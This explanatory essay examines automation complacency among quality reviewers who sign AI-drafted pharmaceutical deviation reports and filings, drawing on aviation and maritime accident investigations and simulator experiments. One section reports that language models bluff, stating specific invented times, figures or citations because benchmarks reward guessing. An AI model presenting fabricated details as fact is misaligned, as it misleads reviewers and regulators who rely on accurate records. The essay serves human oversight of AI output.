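# Automation complacency and the human review of AI-drafted reports and compliance filings in regulated manufacturing

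## What automation complacency is and how it applies to written drafts

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its actual reliability warrants, so that its failures are noticed late or not at all. The term comes from aviation, but people who review documents can fall into the same habit. Suppose a quality reviewer at a medicines factory is deciding whether to sign an eight-page deviation report, the written investigation of a departure from an approved procedure or limit during production. In this case, a mixing tank ran four degrees too warm for twenty minutes. The report is an AI-drafted document, which means that a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes the text and a person then approves it. The timeline is tidy, the root cause seems to follow from it, and the corrective actions sound sensible. The reviewer found nothing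 wrong with the last thirty reports, and eleven more are waiting. Checking the tank's temperature log would take ten minutes, and she sees nothing in the report that gives her a reason to do it.

### Complacency, bias and two kinds of error

Complacency concerns how much a person checks. A crew whose autopilot has held its altitude for years stops comparing it with the altimeter, and a reviewer whose drafting tool has long seemed reliable stops checking its drafts against the temperature log. It is sensible to check a good machine less often than a bad one, so skimming a draft is complacent only when the drafts contain more errors than skimming can catch. A factory that has never measured how often its drafting tool makes errors cannot reliably tell whether its reviewers are being sensible or complacent.

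Automation bias means using an automated system's output instead of seeking out and weighing information oneself. For example, a pilot sees an engine-fire alert and reaches for the shutdown lever without checking the engine's other gauges. Similarly, a reviewer reads in a draft that a worn valve caused the deviation and accepts the explanation without checking the maintenance record. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes the bias as relying too heavily on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. A reviewer who discounts evidence in this way may well open the maintenance record, find that the valve was new, and still look for a way to defend the draft's explanation.

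These habits lead to two kinds of mistake. An omission error is a failure to notice or act on a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, a flight crew may fly on after an engine loses oil pressure because the warning display stays blank. In document review, a draft may not mention a microbial test that the procedure requires after a temperature excursion, and the reviewer may not notice the gap, though she would have asked for the test had she written the report herself. A commission error is accepting or acting on something wrong because the system reported it, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine after a false alert or a reviewer signs a report with two digits of the batch number transposed.

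Overreliance means trusting a system more than its performance justifies, and it covers both complacency and automation bias. Parasuraman and Riley call this "misuse" and trace monitoring failures and biased decisions to it. Researchers differ on how to separate complacency from bias. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, link wrong advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) places both omission and commission errors under automation bias, and treats bias and complacency as overlapping, with attention central to both. The overlapping view seems to fit document review better, since a reviewer who reads too quickly can miss both a wrong number and an absent test. Distinguishing omission from commission is still useful because a reviewer can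 check a wrong statement against its source record, the original data or document that would confirm or refute it, but can notice a missing statement only if she already knows what the report should contain.

### How a language model writes a draft

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of numerical connections. As Bengio and colleagues describe it, developers first train the network on billions or trillions of examples, and the training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections whenever the output is wrong. This stage, called pre-training, produces a base model that has learned the patterns in those examples. In post-training, developers refine the model, partly by rewarding outputs that people prefer or that pass an automatic check.

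To produce a deviation report, a company's drafting tool sends the model a prompt containing instructions, usually a template, and, if the tool is well built, the batch record and equipment logs. The model computes which short piece of text is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats until the report is complete. Nothing in that process compares the finished sentences with the temperature log. Developers can add such steps, for instance by having the system fetch documents from a database before it writes. Bengio and colleagues judge that these additions make failures less likely but usually don't eliminate them.

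*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains statistically why the errors read as smoothly as everything else. Spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the training text, so models learn it very well. A person's birthday follows no pattern, so a model can learn it only if the training text contains it often enough. A model can therefore write a fluent sentence about a birthday with no basis for the date.

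Their argument turns writing into a sorting problem. Take a collection that is half valid statements and half random plausible errors, and use the model's own probabilities to label each one valid or erroneous. If err_iiv is the rate of wrong labels and err the rate at which the model generates errors, then

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V|/|E| is the number of possible valid statements divided by the number of possible plausible errors, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are, which Kalai and colleagues argue is small after pre-training. Every correct birthday has 364 incorrect rivals, so the ratio is tiny as well, and the sorter does badly on dates for which it has no pattern to go by. One consequence is easy to state. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, one should expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays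 wrong.

A factory's internal batch numbers almost never appear in the training text, even less often than birthdays, so the model has to take the right one from the records in the prompt. If those records are missing, the model may still write a plausible number where the sentence needs one.

Kalai and colleagues think post-training often teaches a model to fill gaps with guesses, though it could in principle teach the model to leave them open. They attribute this to the tests developers use to compare models, most of which give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know". A model tuned to such tests does best by always answering. In May 2025, they asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday, telling it to reply only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. They observe that such bluffs tend to be specific, like a student writing "September 30"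 when the honest answer would be "sometime in autumn". An AI-drafted deviation report contains the same kind of bluff if it states that the operator noticed the excursion "at 14:20" when no record gives a time.

Kalai and colleagues point out that human speakers also produce one word at a time, and their bound applies to any model fitted to the distribution of language, so word-by-word writing should not take all the blame for these errors. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reviews other explanations, including a proof that no language model can be free of such errors on every input, and the tendency of human raters to prefer answers that agree with them. If the last explanation is right, a supervisor who types "probably operator error" into the prompt may get a draft that gives operator error as the cause. On the other side, the review cites evidence that larger models have usable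 internal signals of their own uncertainty, but a finished report will not normally include those signals.

People who write reports by hand tend to show where they are unsure. They leave a blank, write "approx.", or produce a clumsy sentence, and an experienced reviewer learns to slow down there. Model prose is much more even. Bengio and colleagues list users' uncritical trust in confident-sounding output among the reasons AI failures raise distinct concerns. They also report that invented content has generally become rarer since January 2025, which improves the drafts but gives reviewers fewer occasions to learn that they need to check.

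### The errors a reviewer faces

"Hallucination" is the usual word for fluent output that is false or unsupported. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) divides it into text that conflicts with known facts or that nobody can verify, and text that conflicts with the instructions or material given to the model. Grouping these errors by the check needed to catch them is more useful to a reviewer.

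In the simplest case, the draft cites a validation report that does not exist. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) distinguishes references to nonexistent works from references to real works with the wrong author, year or other details. In the audit *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), near-correct references far outnumbered pure inventions, although the largest group there consisted of references that may have been genuine and narrowly failed an automatic match. Near-correct references are difficult for reviewers because they look familiar. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) treats fabricated citations and false claims as separate failures, since either can occur without the other. Human authors produced untraceable references before language models existed, so *LLM hallucinations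 in the wild* (2026) counts only the excess over the earlier rate.

A wrong figure may be a copying error, a wrong unit, or a value with no source. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) tests for the last of these by giving the model a document and a question about a value that the document does not contain. A model can also produce a wrong figure when the prompt contains the right material. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 in 2025 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, it answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials.

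A draft can also make claims that its source does not support. For example, it may cite a real laboratory report by the correct number but say "confirmed cause" where the chemist wrote "probable cause", or put the cleaning before the sampling when it came after. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) lists similar errors in scholarly work, including misattributed citations and subtle misstatements of chronology or method. Someone has to read the source to catch these errors, because confirming that it exists is not enough.

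These classifications mostly sort sentences that a model wrote, so they cover missing content less thoroughly. In a factory, omissions may be the most serious errors. For example, a draft might not mention that a test was never run, or that a second batch went through the same tank that afternoon.

Finally, a model could state a rule that was once correct but is now outdated. The US rule on yield calculations, for example, was amended in 2008, and a model trained on text from before and after that year could reproduce either version in the same confident tone.

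### The documents and what a signature asserts

Good manufacturing practice (GMP) is the set of binding rules on how companies make, test and document medicines. The American version, current good manufacturing practice (CGMP), appears in the online federal regulations (eCFR) under *Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Finished Pharmaceuticals*. Central to it is the quality unit, the part of the company that must approve or reject procedures, specifications and batches. The quality unit also has the authority to review production records to make sure that no errors occurred or that any errors were fully investigated.

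The rules lay down duties, and what a signature asserts follows from the duty behind it.

| Document | Purpose | What a signature asserts |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Sets the limits a material or product must meet and the way to sample and test it | The limits and tests are scientifically sound and appropriate |
| Master production record | Gives the ingredients, quantities and full instructions for every batch of a given size | One person prepared it and a second person independently checked it |
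| Batch production record | Documents how workers made one particular batch | Each significant step took place, and named people performed and checked it |
| Deviation report | Explains a discrepancy or failure, with conclusions and follow-up | The investigation was thorough and covered other batches that the problem may have touched |
| Compliance filing | Submits facts to a regulator | The company is answerable for those facts |

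Filings range from whole applications to short notices. For instance, a company that wants to change how it seals the capsules of an approved medicine needs prior approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which bases its decision on what the company tells it.

For electronic records, the eCFR's *Signature manifestations* requires the signer's name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship. The eCFR's *General requirements* requires each signature to belong to one individual and prohibits anyone else from using it. A label like "review" may still not show what the signer checked. BioPharm International printed a question from a company whose documents listed up to ten reviewers. The company's auditor had objected that nobody had defined what each reviewer was supposed to review.

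AI drafting further strains these meanings. The master record needs one person to prepare it and another to check it independently. If a model writes the record and the first person only reads it, arguably no author has worked through the quantities. CGMP allows companies to use computers but requires them to check input and output for accuracy, to a degree that depends on the system's complexity and reliability. The requirement covers formulas, records and data, and whether it extends to every AI-drafted paragraph is open to interpretation. But it rests on the same principle as the definition of complacency, that checking should match a system's actual reliability, which means a company must know how reliable its system is. The FDA has already sent one manufacturer, Purolea, a warning letter in a case involving AI-drafted documents.

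### Reading a draft and watching a process

Most research on complacency, including the cockpit experiments, concerns people who watch a process while it runs. A cockpit has alarms, and a neglected problem usually becomes apparent within minutes. A false sentence in a deviation report triggers no alarm. The batch ships, and the sentence may sit in the file for months until someone rereads it during the yearly product evaluation that CGMP requires, an FDA inspection, or a later investigation that repeats it as established fact. Meanwhile, the reviewer gets no feedback, because a report with an error she missed looks the same to her as a report without errors.

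The reviewer has one advantage over the pilot, which is that she has no set time limit and can reread a page, open the log or telephone the operator. How much this helps depends on how many records are waiting. The quality unit must review a batch's production records before the batch can leave, so finished product may be sitting in the warehouse while she decides.

Reviewers and pilots both work in conditions that encourage complacency. The system is usually right, other work competes for their attention, and checking takes effort but on most days turns up nothing. Reviewers therefore have the same reasons to become complacent as pilots do, but only evidence can show whether they behave the same way.

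### What makes a review meaningful

A meaningful review is done by someone with the knowledge, time, sources and authority to find errors and reject the draft. The evidence for it includes results, not only a signature. The CGMP rules don't use the term, but they require much of what it describes. Staff must have the education, training and experience for their functions, and there must be enough of them, which is the closest the rules come to requiring enough time. The quality unit has access to the production records and the power to reject.

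The demand for results goes further than these provisions. A reviewer who has sent back no drafts in a year may be getting excellent drafts or may have stopped reading them closely, and their signature looks the same either way. To tell the difference, a company needs the detection rate, which is the share of errors in a draft that a reviewer finds. It cannot calculate this rate from ordinary work, because nobody knows how many errors those drafts contained. It can calculate it with planted errors, which are known errors that someone puts into a test draft.

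## Aircraft and ship accidents in which crews trusted the automation

Accident investigators can often learn things that a factory reviewing its own paperwork cannot. They may recover a second-by-second recording of what the automation did, sometimes with the crew's voices, and compare it with the instruments that were working at the time. In accidents in 1972, 1995 and 2013, crews left a task to an automatic system that had stopped doing it. Each time, another instrument within the crew's reach would have shown the error.

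### Eastern Air Lines 401

On the night of 29 December 1972, a Lockheed L-1011 airliner with 176 people on board was approaching Miami when the green light that confirms the nose wheel is down did not come on. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what followed in *Eastern Air Lines, Inc., L-1011, N310EA* (1973). The crew broke off the landing at 23:34, climbed to 2,000 feet and headed west over the Everglades. At 23:36 the captain told the first officer to engage the autopilot, which left the first officer free to take the faulty light apart. He removed the cover but jammed it while putting it back.

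The autopilot could hold a fixed altitude or, in a more basic mode, only keep the nose at its current angle, which the pilots could change with light pressure on the control wheel. A push of 15 or 20 pounds, depending on which of two computers was running, cancelled the altitude hold and left the autopilot in the basic mode, but the engagement lever did not move. Normally the only signs were a small light going out and the letters "ALT" disappearing from the pilots' panels.

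The altitude hold probably disengaged at 23:37:24. The NTSB thought the captain might have leaned on the control wheel as he turned to send the flight engineer below to look at the nose gear. The aircraft dropped 100 feet and then levelled off. About two minutes later one or both pilots reduced power, most likely because the speed had gradually increased, and the aircraft began to descend.

Both bulbs in the aircraft's nose-gear light had burned out. At 23:40:38 a half-second chime signalled that the aircraft had strayed 250 feet from the selected altitude, but nobody in the cockpit remarked on it. The amber light that should also have flashed did not work below 2,500 feet on Eastern's aircraft. A minute later the approach controller saw a reading of 900 feet on his radar and asked how things were coming along. The crew replied that they would like to turn back. He took this to mean that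 all was well, because his display sometimes showed wrong altitudes for a few sweeps. At 23:42:05 the first officer said, "We did something to the altitude." The aircraft hit the ground seven seconds later. The crash killed 99 people, and two more died later of their injuries.

The altimeters and vertical speed indicators would have shown the descent throughout. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the crew's failure to monitor the instruments during the last four minutes, while the landing-gear problem distracted them. It added that crews rely more on automatic systems as those systems become more reliable, and that the captain had not made sure one pilot was monitoring the flight.

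It is debatable how far this was complacency, because the crew were busy, and a busy crew can miss an altimeter without having any settled trust in the autopilot. Gawron (2019), in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, summarises an analysis by Jones and Endsley of 143 incidents that aviation staff reported to NASA between 1986 and 1992. The main problem was failure to monitor, most often because of task distraction, and Gawron gives Eastern 401 as an example. Still, all three men were able to turn to a light bulb at once because they trusted the autopilot.

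### Asiana 214, and a different failure on Air France 447

Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777, struck a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco at about 11:28 a.m. on 6 July 2013. Three of its 291 passengers died. According to the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014), the aircraft was well above the normal approach path five nautical miles from the runway. To descend faster, the pilot flying chose an autopilot mode, but it made the aircraft start climbing toward a higher altitude that was already set in the system. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.

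That last action switched the autothrottle, which adjusts engine power to keep a chosen speed, to a mode labelled HOLD. In HOLD, the autothrottle leaves the levers where the pilot put them and no longer controls speed. The pilot flying expected it to keep controlling speed. He didn't notice the change, and neither did the instructor monitoring him or the third pilot observing from behind.

Asiana required a stable approach by 500 feet. At that height the aircraft was only slightly high, and its speed had just reached the correct 137 knots but was still falling. The Flight Safety Foundation, a safety organisation that publishes accident summaries, calls these indications deceptive, unlike two others: the thrust levers were at idle and the aircraft was descending too fast. The crew noticed the low speed at about 200 feet and tried to abandon the landing below 100 feet, when the aircraft could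 no longer climb away. The airspeed indicators had shown the loss of speed throughout, and the lights beside the runway that show a pilot's approach angle had turned red.

*Asiana 214*, from the trade publication AIN, lists the official causes of the accident: a mismanaged descent, the unintended deactivation of automatic speed control, inadequate monitoring of airspeed and a late decision to go around. The Christian Science Monitor reported that the NTSB also faulted the complexity of the autothrottle and Boeing's training materials, which did not make clear when the system stops maintaining speed. Asiana accepted that its pilots were at fault but argued that the aircraft's warning was inadequate, according to AIN's *Asiana Critical of Boeing 777's Autothrottle Design* (2014). The crew did not monitor the airspeed closely enough and also misunderstood when the autothrottle would maintain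 it, and telling such a crew to watch more closely addresses only the first of these failures.

The loss of Air France 447 over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 was a different kind of accident from those it is often listed with. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and at 02:10 UTC the autopilot disconnected with a warning. The crew knew at once that they had to fly the Airbus A330 by hand, at high altitude and without reliable speed readings. The pilot flying raised the nose, the aircraft stalled, and it hit the sea a little over four minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. The case bears mainly on what happens to manual skill when automation does most of the flying. The nearest equivalent in a factory would be an outage of the drafting tool that forces staff to write an urgent investigation report themselves after years of only approving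 drafts.

### The *Royal Majesty*

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston just after noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. Its autopilot steered along a programmed track, using positions from a GPS receiver. At about 12:30 the navigator compared the GPS position with one from Loran-C, an older system that used radio stations on land, and the two agreed to within about a mile. The GPS antenna cable then came loose. According to the reconstruction in the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the signal first dropped out at 12:52 and was permanently lost by 13:12.

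The receiver kept supplying positions, but it had switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed, and doesn't account for drift caused by wind and current. The receiver chirped for one second and showed the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a display three inches high. It also marked its data as invalid in the signal it sent to the autopilot, but the autopilot's makers had not programmed it to detect that mark because they expected any device that identified itself as a GPS receiver to send only satellite positions. The receiver had a connection for an external alarm, but nobody had attached one.

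For the next 33 hours the wind and sea carried the ship west-southwest while the bridge displays put it on its track. (The NTSB speaks of more than 34 hours, which is closer to the length of the whole voyage.) The officers did have checks, but several of them could not have caught this error:

- An alarm compared the GPS position with the autopilot's own dead reckoning and sounded if they differed by more than 200 metres. Both calculations now used the same compass and speed log, so they drifted off together and the alarm stayed silent.
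- The officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, as the master required. They copied the coordinates from the GPS.
- The radar screen showed a map with the ship on its intended track, using the same GPS data.

Loran-C would have exposed the error. The chief officer testified that he compared the two systems at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day and found them about a mile apart. That is hard to reconcile with the ship's actual position, and the NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two. The depth sounder was another independent source, but its alarm, normally set to three metres of water under the keel, was still at the harbour setting of zero. At the usual setting, it might have warned the second officer as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

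At about 18:45 the chief officer saw a radar target when and where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes. The target was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck some 17 miles west of the lanes. Glare on the water kept him from identifying it by eye, but he told the master that the ship had passed the entrance buoy. The second officer took over at 20:00 and never found the next buoy. When the master asked about it, the second officer said he had seen it, and he later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported red lights high up on the port side, and later blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing. At 22:25 the ship ran onto a shoal ten miles east of Nantucket Island. Nobody was hurt, and damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

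The NTSB named the officers' overreliance on the automated bridge as part of the probable cause. It also blamed the cruise line's failure to train them adequately, deficiencies in the system's design and procedures, and the second officer's inaction. It thought the officers may have believed that three and a half years of reliable GPS had made a second source of position data unnecessary. The autopilot's manual had warned that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that works faultlessly.

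Of the three accidents, the *Royal Majesty* is the most like the review of an incorrect document, because the officers repeatedly checked a main display that was wrong. The crews of Eastern 401 and Asiana 214 did not look at their main instruments, which were correct. The positions on the *Royal Majesty*'s display were plausible and in the usual format, and they agreed with the chart because the officers had copied them onto it. A reviewer does much the same when she checks the batch number in an AI-drafted deviation report against a summary that the same tool produced, since the two would match even if the number were wrong.

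A reviewer can also make a mistake like misidentifying the buoy. Suppose a draft lists a worn valve as the cause of a problem. The reviewer opens the maintenance system, finds a valve replacement in the right week and moves on, without noticing that the valve belonged to another tank. She consulted an independent source, but the draft had led her to expect what she found. A reviewer who signs for a check she did not make, because the draft looked right, misleads the next person much as the second officer misled the master.

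The NTSB cites Wiener and Curry's 1980 paper on flight-deck automation for the idea of a "primary/backup inversion", in which people come to rely on the backup warning as the primary one. The officers had come to wait for the position alarm, the backup, rather than check the receiver for the letters that were the primary sign of a lost signal. If a drafting tool highlights passages that it cannot match to a record, reviewers may come to read only those passages.

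### Where the word came from, and whether it explains anything

In 1976 NASA began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports of incidents from pilots, controllers and others. Its analysts used "complacency", already an everyday accusation, as one of their codes for classifying reports. Gawron gives the definition as a self-satisfaction that may lead to a lack of vigilance "based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". This combines an attitude (self-satisfaction), a belief (that the system is fine) and a possible result (not watching). An incident report may give good evidence that someone wasn't watching but almost no evidence that they were self-satisfied.

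Earl Wiener, a psychologist who studied cockpit automation, asked in 1981 whether the term "complacency" was useful to air safety. He reported a survey of 100 highly experienced airline captains in which more than half called complacency a leading factor in accidents. The survey is good evidence of what captains believed but weaker evidence about the accidents themselves, since captains know no better than anyone else what a dead crew was thinking.

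In the early 2000s Sidney Dekker, writing with David Woods and with Erik Hollnagel, objected more thoroughly, arguing that terms such as complacency and loss of situation awareness (knowing what is going on around one) are folk models, familiar labels that feel like explanations. Such a label replaces one broad description with another and doesn't break the event down into anything measurable. It is also very hard to refute, because the reasoning can be circular. An investigator could say that the *Royal Majesty*'s officers didn't use the Loran-C because they were complacent, then cite their failure to use it as evidence of complacency. Once an investigator knows how a voyage ended, almost any check that the crew left out can be called complacency, and the investigator may stop before examining the unread data mark or the missing alarm.

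Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008 that situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation are scientific constructs supported by a large body of experiments. Researchers can measure each of these through behaviour, physiology and people's own ratings, separately from how well someone performs the task. This answers the charge of circularity, provided that researchers have taken those measurements. If an experimenter records how often people look at a gauge, for example, and finds that those with the more reliable machine look less and miss more failures, the experimenter has observed the reduced looking directly rather than inferring it from the misses.

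The objection seems to apply to most accident reports but not to the concept of complacency itself. A factory could test whether its reviewers are complacent, and might find that they are not, by counting how often they open the source records and comparing that with the error rate in the drafts.

### The limits of accident reports

A good investigation establishes how a failure was possible. The NTSB could show by testing the equipment that a disconnected antenna made the receiver send dead-reckoned positions, and that the autopilot accepted them. That finding does not depend on anyone's state of mind. Investigators can also establish that an independent source was working and what it would have shown.

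Accident reports are much weaker evidence of why people did not look. The flight recorder on Eastern 401 logged 62 measurements, but none shows where the pilots were looking. Survivors testify after they know the outcome, and they may have licences to protect. Accidents also have several causes, which are hard to separate. The NTSB listed fatigue as a contributing factor in the Asiana 214 crash, alongside training, supervision and the design of the autothrottle, and nobody can rerun the approach with a rested crew to see how much fatigue mattered.

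Accident reports also cannot show what share of automation failures people miss, or how that share changes as a machine becomes more reliable, because investigators mostly see the cases that ended badly. Other crews have presumably bumped an autopilot out of altitude hold and noticed within seconds. Others may have flown for hours without looking at an altimeter and come to no harm.

### How aviation changed the job of monitoring

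Some of the changes after these accidents were to equipment. After Eastern 401, the NTSB recommended that the amber altitude light also flash at low heights, and urged the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to speed up its rules on ground-proximity warnings, which alert a crew when the aircraft is getting too close to the ground. The FAA made these warnings compulsory on large airliners in the mid-1970s. They give the crew a second source of information, even when the crew doesn't suspect a problem.

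Changing crews' behavior took longer. Eastern 401's crew already knew from training and ordinary good practice that one pilot should watch the flight at all times, but no one said which pilot that was. From about 1980, airlines began to teach crew resource management, which covers how a crew divides its tasks and how a junior member challenges a senior one. The problem persisted. In a 1994 study of 37 major US airline accidents involving crew error, the NTSB found failures of monitoring or challenging in 31.

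The FAA then made monitoring a defined job. In 2003 its guidance on cockpit procedures replaced the title "pilot not flying" with "pilot monitoring", because the old title described what the pilot was not doing. A later rule, which airlines had to meet by March 2019, requires any pilot who is at the controls but not flying to carry out the monitoring duties in the airline's manual. Manuals typically have one pilot announce a change of autopilot mode and the other confirm it on the display, and have the monitoring pilot call out when speed or descent rate passes a stated limit. A 2014 Flight Safety Foundation guide also advises crews to put off other work during the phases of flight when an unnoticed deviation would leave the least time to recover, such as the last thousand feet before levelling off.

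The NTSB asked the *Royal Majesty*'s owners to require officers to use more than one source for the ship's position and to tell the master if they failed to find an important buoy. The second requirement would make officers act when an expected confirmation was missing.

The effect of the new monitoring duties is hard to isolate. Airline accidents have become much rarer since the 1970s, but aircraft, engines, training and air traffic control all improved over the same years. Giving someone the title of pilot monitoring is not enough. On Asiana 214 the pilot monitoring was an instructor, and a third pilot was watching from behind him, but the speed still fell to about 103 knots before the aircraft hit the seawall.

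## What experiments found about people who check automation

Experimenters can measure how automation affects people's checking, which accident investigators have to guess at. They decide when the automation will fail, count how many people notice, and compare them with people who do the same task without automation. Since about 1990, they have done this mostly in flight simulators, which range from a few gauges on a desktop computer to full cockpits.

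### Monitoring alongside other work

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported what they considered the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people flew a simple flight simulation in four half-hour sessions. They kept a target centred and managed the fuel by hand, while an automatic routine monitored the engine gauges and dealt with malfunctions. Participants had to spot any malfunctions the routine missed. The share of malfunctions it caught stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for the others.

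People using an automated routine with constant reliability detected 33% of the malfunctions it missed, while people using one with variable reliability detected 82%. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. When watching the gauges was the only task, people caught nearly all the malfunctions, regardless of the routine's reliability. The malfunctions were therefore easy enough to see, and people missed them because they had other tasks and the routine's reliability stayed constant. The 33% includes people whose routine was constantly poor, so constant reliability may make people less watchful even when it is low.

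Failures recurred throughout those sessions, whereas a good drafting tool might make a serious error once in several months. Molloy and Parasuraman's *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996) comes closer to that rate, with only one failure per participant in a 30-minute session. About half of the participants who also had to do a tracking task and manage fuel missed the failure, and more of them caught it in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. Performance did not decline among participants who only monitored the engine gauges, but it did decline over the session in a much simpler watching task.

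### Wrong advice and missing advice

In those experiments, the automation performed a task and sometimes failed. Other researchers studied automation that advises people what to do, which is more like an AI-drafted report that proposes a root cause.

In 1992 Kathleen Mosier, Everett Palmer and Asaf Degani gave airline crews in a simulator an engine emergency with conflicting signs of which engine was worse. Some crews used a paper checklist, and others used an electronic one that sensed the aircraft's condition and completed items itself. Of the crews with the electronic checklist, 75% shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those with paper. The crews with the electronic checklist also discussed less of the evidence before deciding. Working through a paper checklist requires someone to look at each instrument in turn, much as writing a deviation report from scratch requires someone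 to open the temperature log.

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka described an experiment that compared people with and without an aid on the same events. (She published what appears to be the same experiment with Mosier and Mark Burdick in 1999.) Eighty students flew eight simulated flights, tracking a target while they watched four gauges and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them what to do. Skitka told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

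The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, and students without it missed 0.18. On six other events the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times. Only one student made none of these commission errors, while 23% made all six. The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%.

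Students with the aid still scored higher overall. They responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for students without it, because they did so much better on the events where the aid was right. This scoring counts every event equally, but a manufacturer is unlikely to accept one wrong batch number in exchange for two better-worded paragraphs. A higher average score therefore doesn't show whether an aid has made a manufacturer's documents safer.

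Students in a laboratory have little at stake, so *Automation Bias* (1998), by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, tested professional pilots used to "glass cockpits", which have computer screens in place of most dials. The pilots missed 55% of the automation failures that came without a warning. When a false message reported an engine fire, every pilot shut the engine down, although there were no other signs of a fire. Afterwards, 67% remembered seeing at least one confirming sign that had not been there.

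That false memory matters to anyone who relies on a reviewer's account of a review. The pilots believed what they reported. They knew what normally accompanies an engine fire and, as Mosier and colleagues put it, "remembered" the cues they expected. A reviewer who approved "worn valve" as a root cause could, two months later, sincerely but wrongly recall seeing a worn valve recorded in a maintenance entry. Telling pilots they would be accountable for their performance did not significantly change how they performed.

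Missing advice can also mislead people who are looking carefully. In 2004 Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues tested how specialists read breast X-rays with and without a computer aid that marks suspicious areas. Of the cancers that the aid left unmarked, readers without it detected 46% and readers with it detected 21%. Readers with the aid seem to have treated the lack of a mark as evidence that the area was healthy. Similarly, if a draft lists three other batches that the warm mixing tank may have affected, a reviewer can take the list as a sign that someone has looked for a fourth and found none.

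### How attention drifts away

The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* explains both complacency and automation bias by where people direct their attention.

A person with several tasks can attend closely to only some of them at a time. Checking the automated task takes time from the others, which may visibly go wrong if neglected. At first she checks often, but she nearly always finds that the automation is right, so checking seems less worthwhile and she does it less often or less carefully. Nothing bad happens and she saves effort, which reinforces the habit. By the time the automation fails, she is looking elsewhere, or looking at the right place without taking much in.

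This would explain why the 1993 effect vanished when monitoring the gauges was the only task, since nothing else competed for attention. It also fits the tendency of omission and commission errors to occur together, because a person who doesn't look at the gauge will miss an event the aid failed to announce and will follow an instruction the gauge contradicts.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch tested the learning part of the explanation in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012). They expected two feedback loops, one in which correct advice gradually raises trust and reduces checking, and one in which a failure lowers trust and increases checking much more sharply. Students worked with an aid that diagnosed faults. Among those who received a wrong diagnosis at the start, stated trust fell steeply and recovered only after the aid had been right about 20 times. Students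 who saw no failure trusted the aid more as the session went on.

Checking followed trust less closely. Even after their trust had recovered, the students who had seen the early failure still opened 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for the others. A longer run of correct advice also did not make people more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. Among those with no earlier failure, 6 of 22 accepted one after five correct diagnoses, and 3 of 22 after twenty. With so few people, the difference could be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that people grow steadily more careless with every success.

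People's stated opinions of a machine therefore seem to be a poor guide to how they check it. Skitka's students thought their aid was less reliable than it was, yet still followed it when it contradicted instruments they knew to be perfect. Similarly, a survey finding that a factory's reviewers are "appropriately sceptical" of the drafting tool reveals little about how often they open the temperature log.

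### Looking without seeing

Manzey and colleagues found that failing to look accounts for only about half of complacency, so a company cannot solve the problem just by making sure that people look.

Manzey and colleagues studied engineering students running a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. Valves could leak or jam and sensors could fail, and each fault produced its own pattern of readings. Each reading stayed hidden until the student clicked on it, then appeared for ten seconds, so the computer recorded which readings each student opened. In the first experiment, 42 students had an aid that named the fault, and 14 worked without one. All had a long practice session and passed a test on the faults. The researchers told the students with the aid that it was highly reliable but imperfect, and that they should check its diagnosis before ordering a repair.

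The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses in a row and then a wrong one. Of the 42 students with the aid, 18 accepted the wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 students without it diagnosed the same fault correctly. Seven of the 18 students who accepted it had skipped some of the readings they needed to check it. The other 11 had opened every reading needed to show that the diagnosis was false but still ordered the wrong repair.

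The timing suggests that these 11 didn't notice the contradiction, rather than seeing it and deciding to believe the aid. Students who missed the error kept to their usual pace, as if nothing had surprised them, while those who caught it spent noticeably longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, presumably because something didn't fit.

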